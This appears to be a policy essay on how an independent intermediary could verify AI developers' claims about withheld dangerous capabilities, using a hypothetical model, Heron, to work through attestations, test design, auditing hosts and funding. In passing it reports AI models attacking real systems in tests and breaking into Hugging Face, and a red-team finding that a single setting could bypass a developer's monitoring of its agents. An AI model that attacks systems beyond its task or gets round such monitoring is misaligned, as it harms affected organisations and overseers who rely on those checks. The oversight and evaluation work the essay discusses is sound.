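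The Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need, and says developers choose when and how deeply to involve them. Charnock and colleagues are more concerned about what evaluators miss when they see too little. They think developers could already offer grey-box access safely, with precautions such as temporary accounts and records of everything the evaluator does. Both positions are reasonable for a developer that wants an honest opinion, but the Forum's members are the companies under assessment, and its approach lets them choose an evaluator that asks for less.

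Anthropic used that freedom in September. In the same week that the Financial Times reported AISI's exclusion, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to another institute, which had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). AISI had recently published an embarrassing account of Mythos 5's behavior, and outsiders can't rule out that this made Anthropic less willing to invite AISI back, even if the other institute does excellent work.

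## What would an intermediary for withheld AI capabilities need?

A coordinator handling a flaw in a home router can rely on several things that are missing when an AI developer withholds a dangerous capability. Most of these differences only change how an intermediary should work, but one prevents it from handling some dangers.

### Where the comparison with software flaws fails

Patching a flaw ends both the danger and the need for secrecy, but a dangerous capability often has no patch. The developer can restrict its own model or train it to refuse, but other developers' models may soon have the same ability. Sometimes people can repair the target instead, as when vendors fix the flaws that a model finds or a bank replaces its encryption. In biology there may be nothing anyone can repair quickly, though an attestation could still help a regulator decide whether to restrict the model, or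 a health ministry decide what medicines to stock. An intermediary can therefore be useful even without a patch, but it has to start by working out who could act on the information and what they need to know.

When CTS Labs reported flaws in AMD's processors, AMD was well informed enough to challenge the claims. A developer reporting a capability of its own model is both finder and vendor, so its claim has no well-informed opponent. The intermediary can supply an opponent by assigning one checker to look for other explanations of the result, such as hidden human help or memorized answers. If the capability threatens another company's product, that company should see the relevant evidence too.

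No outside finder can threaten to publish a withheld capability, so a developer that prefers silence can ignore an intermediary forever. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, but that puts some pressure only on companies that have already made a claim. A voluntary intermediary can therefore check only the dangers that developers choose to announce, and it would take a law to make them reveal the rest.

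Because no patch is coming, the embargo has no natural end, and the risk of a leak keeps growing. The intermediary can address this by setting a review date and destroying its copies of the evidence early.

The model also changes after the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A finding that a model took over a simulated network in March will remain true, but an estimate of the attack's cost will soon be too high, and a finding that the model couldn't do something will soon be worthless. An attestation therefore has to name the version tested and carry an expiry date. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so rerunning the old tests may not be enough.

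### From a claim to an attestation

Suppose a developer, Northlake, announces that its unreleased model, Heron, finds software flaws better than almost any human. That is too vague to test, so the intermediary first needs a precise claim from Northlake. They agree on the claim that Heron, given the source code of a widely used program and $2,000 of computing, will find a previously unknown flaw and use it to take control of the program, without human help, at least 30% of the time. This covers whether the capability exists, how reliable it is and how much it costs to use. It doesn't cover harm, which no test of the model could settle. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly proposes assessments that confirm or refute a developer's claims.

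Northlake then makes a dated commitment by publishing the hash of a file. The file contains the claim, a fingerprint of Heron's weights, the prompts and tools Northlake plans to use, and a long random string that prevents others from guessing the contents and checking their guess against the hash. After that, Northlake can't substitute a better model or weaken the claim without being detected.

Northlake shouldn't choose the checkers alone, because it could pick friendly ones. A rule from commercial arbitration would work here. Northlake picks one team from an approved list, a group of banks and hospitals picks another, and those two teams pick a third. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, also calls for several evaluation organizations with different expertise. But every extra person could leak the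 secret, so each team should have only two members, and only members who need the working attacks should see them. Apollo Research already limits sensitive information to as few people as practical.

The checkers also have to disclose their financial interests. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and require everyone else involved to disclose any they own. Those rules are too narrow for Northlake's case, because the result could also affect the share prices of security companies and of the companies whose programs Heron breaks. Everyone who sees the evidence, including Northlake's own staff, should disclose shares in any of these companies and agree not to trade them until the attestation has been public for several days.

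Before testing starts, the checkers write down how they will choose the programs, what counts as success and which results will earn which grade. They draw 30 programs at random from a public list of 400. They get another ten from companies that lend unpublished code, because Northlake could have searched all 400 in advance and trained Heron on the flaws it found. To succeed, Heron has to retrieve a random string the checkers have hidden on an isolated machine. The checkers then ask the program's vendor whether the flaw was already known.

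The checkers run the tests at Northlake's offices so that the weights never leave. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that working on site allows stronger physical security than remote access, and suggests supervising evaluators and limiting what they take away. Inspectors already work on site at nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses. Northlake's engineers may help the checkers get the most out of Heron, but the engineers log everything they do and don't see the list of programs in advance. The machines have no internet connection because models attacked real systems in AISI's July tests.

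An intermediary would need more than on-site access. When the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the general point in its title.

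The 40 tests would cost up to $80,000 in computing. By the Wilson method, 18 successes are the fewest that put the whole 95% interval above 30%, so the checkers set 18 as the bar for a strong attestation. If Heron's true success rate were 10%, its chance of reaching 18 would be less than one in a million. The chance would be about 79% at a true rate of 50%, but only about 3% at exactly 30%, so Northlake has a good reason to claim a lower success rate than it believes Heron has.

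If Heron succeeded on 20 of the 40 programs, the strong attestation might read:

> We confirm the claim. In March 2027 we tested the version of Heron that matches the published fingerprint. It took control of 20 of the 40 programs we chose, using flaws their vendors did not know about, with no human help and at most $2,000 of computing per program. Its success rate on similar programs is probably between 35% and 65%. We did not test Heron against defended networks, and we have no finding on how much harm its release would cause. This statement expires on September 30, 2027.

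With 11 successes, the checkers could confirm that the capability exists but not how reliable it is:

> We confirm that Heron can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used programs for at most $2,000 each. It did so in 11 of 40 attempts, so its success rate is probably between 16% and 43%. We can neither confirm nor reject the claimed rate of at least 30%.

With two successes, they would refuse:

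> We do not confirm the claim. Heron succeeded in 2 of 40 attempts, so its success rate under the agreed conditions is probably between 1% and 17%. Northlake chose the prompts and tools. Other methods might achieve more, and this result is not evidence that Heron is safe to release.

A bank that reads the strong version has good reason to pay for faster patching. A bank that reads the partial version might do the same, since an attacker could try many programs, but it shouldn't rely on Northlake's figures. A refusal gives the bank no new reason to act and some reason to doubt Northlake's next announcement. If the checkers refuse because Northlake denied them access, they need to say so, because a bank learns much less from a test that never happened than from one that Heron failed.

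The review is due six months after the tests. At the pace AISI measured for cybersecurity tasks, models would by then be able to complete tasks more than twice as long. In the meantime, the checkers report the 20 new flaws to the vendors through coordinated disclosure. If they also publish a hash of each attack program and release the program once there is a patch, outsiders can check much of the attestation themselves, and the secrecy has an end point it previously lacked. At the review, the checkers test the current version, explain why the old statement still holds, or let it lapse.

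Northlake also needs a way to disagree without having a veto. It gets two weeks to correct factual errors and ask for dangerous details to be cut. Someone outside both organizations settles any dispute over a cut, and the checkers state whether the cuts affect the conclusion, as Charnock and colleagues recommend. If the three teams disagree, they publish the disagreement. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That delay is reasonable for a security hole, but not for an unflattering test result.

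Northlake might still withdraw from a test that was going badly. So every few months, the intermediary should publish how many cases it opened and how many ended without an attestation. It wouldn't need to name the companies or the subjects, so the figures would reveal little confidential information.

### Who could run it

Five kinds of host could run such a procedure, or replace part of it.

| Host | What it can confirm | Leaks | Free-riding | Capture |
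|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Most claims, including those that need classified knowledge | Vetted staff, but an obvious target for spies | Taxpayers pay, and other countries benefit for nothing | May want to use the secret, or bend to politicians |
| Hired auditor | Existence, reliability and cost, given enough access | Staff work for rival developers and may change jobs | Little, if the developer pays | Wants to be hired again |
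| Standing expert panel | Mathematical arguments and other evidence that experts can judge on paper | Members have colleagues and outside jobs | Volunteers work while everyone else benefits | Members' employers and investments |
| Industry body | Repeats of its members' tests | Rivals may learn each other's secrets | Members may leave the work to each other | Its members are the companies it would check |
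| Cryptographic proof | Only what a program can check | Nobody outside the developer sees the secret | Everyone can verify the proof, but few will inspect the program | No checker to capture, but the developer may write the program |

An industry body looks like the weakest choice for confirming a claim to outsiders. It could still write shared test methods, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that assessors' results are hard to compare because they have no common technical standards. Cryptographic proof is the best option for the few claims it works for.

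The other hosts suit different secrets. Hired auditors suit Heron, provided that Northlake doesn't control their income, because the tests need engineers and several weeks of work. An expert panel is better for a new attack on encryption, which may come down to whether an argument is correct. CIRG showed that such a panel can produce a useful assessment in two weeks, though it took Anthropic's word about the attacks Anthropic hadn't found. A government agency best suits a claim about biological weapons, since private auditors may not be able to test it legally. But an intelligence agency shouldn't be the only one to check a weakness in encryption.

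### Proposals for audits, and who would pay

Brundage and colleagues propose the most detailed system of private audits. It has four levels, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Duration | Example of a conclusion | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | $300,000 to $600,000 |
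| 2, moderate | Months | The auditor repeated the company's own capability tests and got the same results | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The levels are designed mainly for assurances of safety, where the worry is what the company might be hiding. A claim of danger is easier to check because Northlake could deceive the checkers only by faking successes, which is difficult when they choose the programs and hide the strings. A test like Heron's could therefore give strong evidence at roughly the cost of a level 1 audit. Confirming that Northlake has no other model as dangerous as Heron would take level 3 or 4, and neither is feasible yet.

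The audited company usually pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues consider this a serious weakness even when the fee doesn't depend on the findings, since the auditor may hope for more work. They call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. At level 3, the money would have to come from someone other than the company. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to be confident that their funding will continue after an unflattering report.

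A shared fund would meet both concerns. If six developers each paid $1 million a year into a fund that assigned the auditors, the fund could buy 10 to 20 level 1 audits. No developer could punish an auditor by withdrawing business, though the fund would need a board that the developers didn't control. Requiring the payment would also stop a developer from leaving the cost to its rivals.

Companies have begun to give auditors access, on terms the companies set. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found several previously unknown weaknesses, including a way to bypass the monitoring by changing a single setting. This is good evidence that outsiders can find weaknesses that a developer's staff have missed.

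In November OpenAI began a pilot with four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) under rules that cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo is sending six people for four months. It negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Every assessor should insist on that right, because readers can't weigh a finding without knowing what the assessor was prevented from seeing.

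The White House has also obtained promises from SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the promises are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the arrangement and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells such audits, and stricter rules might well favor established firms like it, but the question is fair. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit that would accredit auditors, inspect their work and have the power to remove them, modeled on the one that oversees US financial auditors.

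The Illinois law SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's safety requirements, not whether a withheld attack works.

### Compulsory vetting and international checks

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the think tank Third Way, argues that the most powerful models should need US government clearance before release. Sexton considers the present system arbitrary. In June the government used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company found a way around the model's safeguards, but did not use them against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable.

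CAISI could do the vetting at public expense. Sexton thinks its $15 million budget is far too small and wants at least $100 million a year. Alternatively, the government could license private companies, which the developers would pay. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, such a company would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce about a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton warns that the private companies could end up approving models without real scrutiny, and that the White House could interfere more easily if CAISI were in charge.

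Either version would require a developer to show its model to someone, which a voluntary intermediary can't do. But a rule that applies only before release would miss a model that the developer never intends to sell, so the duty to report dangers during development is more useful for such models. Neither version would necessarily help the bank, which needs to know what the government confirmed, not just whether a model may go on sale. A vetting law should therefore require the agency to publish a short attestation whenever it confirms a danger that others can prepare for.

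International proposals are mostly meant to show that countries are obeying an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this. Three rely on technology: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. States could start using these human methods fairly soon, but much of the technology still has to be built or tested against attempts to cheat.

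These methods cover projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. They could help establish which model a developer trained and whether it really got a given test result. They would miss a dangerous discovery that an existing model made on a few machines. Baker and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes, philanthropists and DARPA fund the research. States would presumably have to share the running costs, and each would be tempted to pay less than its share. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that some experts expect the chip-based methods to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think they are impossible.

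### Would confirmation help rivals?

Confirming a secret gives other people a reason to look for it, as Gidney complained about Google's proof. Suppose a rival would spend $10 million trying to copy a result if it thought the result was at least 60% likely to be real. If the developer's announcement persuaded the rival that the chance was 50%, and an attestation raised that to 90%, the attestation would have caused the rival to spend the money.

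The objection is strong when people would be surprised that something is possible at all, as with an attack on an encryption method that experts had trusted for decades. The intermediary should then confirm the result privately to the people who can replace the method, and publish only the advice that everyone needs. It should never be the first to reveal that a secret exists. The objection is much weaker for Heron, because every large developer is already training models to find flaws and would learn little from hearing that one had succeeded. An intermediary would also reveal less if it always had several cases open.

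### Would it make companies look better than they deserve?

A company can point to its auditors even if it has told them little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than they protect people. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will lead to meaningful oversight. OpenAI's chief executive promised evaluators "employee level" access, but the company's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

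The UK AISI argues that outside evaluators often have legitimacy because they are independent and have no conflicts of interest. That is true of some, but a developer can use their legitimacy to promote claims they never checked. Northlake, for instance, could advertise Heron as "independently confirmed" to be the best hacker in the world, when the evaluators had found only that it could break into at least 30% of certain programs.

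This is a good argument against vague seals of approval, but a much weaker one against a narrow attestation that lists what the checkers didn't test. The contract should forbid Northlake from quoting only part of the attestation, and let the checkers correct it publicly if it does. Refusals have to be public too. If an intermediary can't get those terms, it should decline the work, because an attestation that the developer can edit may be worse than none.

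### Could anyone be trusted across borders?

A Chinese bank has little reason to believe an American agency's account of an American model, and vice versa. Allies also have trouble cooperating. The White House, for example, asked developers to keep new models from AISI. Export law may also bar a developer from showing a foreign checker anything.

Some claims don't need a shared checker, because a bank in any country can set the developer a challenge problem. For Heron, checkers in several countries could each supply their own programs, and Northlake could run the same committed model on all of them without showing the weights to anyone abroad. Confirmations from checkers backed by rival governments would be especially convincing, since those checkers would be unlikely to share a motive for lying.

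They would still have to trust Northlake to run the model it had committed to, without human help. *Confidential computing*, a security feature of recent chips, could reduce this problem. It lets the developer and the checker run code they have both inspected, using the developer's model and the checker's tests. Each keeps its own material secret from the other, and both learn only the result. Anthropic and AISI have tried this with software from OpenMined, a nonprofit, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cautions that some governments could probably defeat the protection. It suggests that countries could jointly build and guard neutral data centers for the most sensitive tests.

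No such center exists for this purpose, and a government that considers a model a military secret probably wouldn't send it to one. So the objection holds for secrets that checkers can judge only by examining them closely, such as a biological design or an unpublished mathematical attack. For those, each country will probably rely on its own experts. A bank in another country can learn more from how that country's government protects its own systems than from what it announces.
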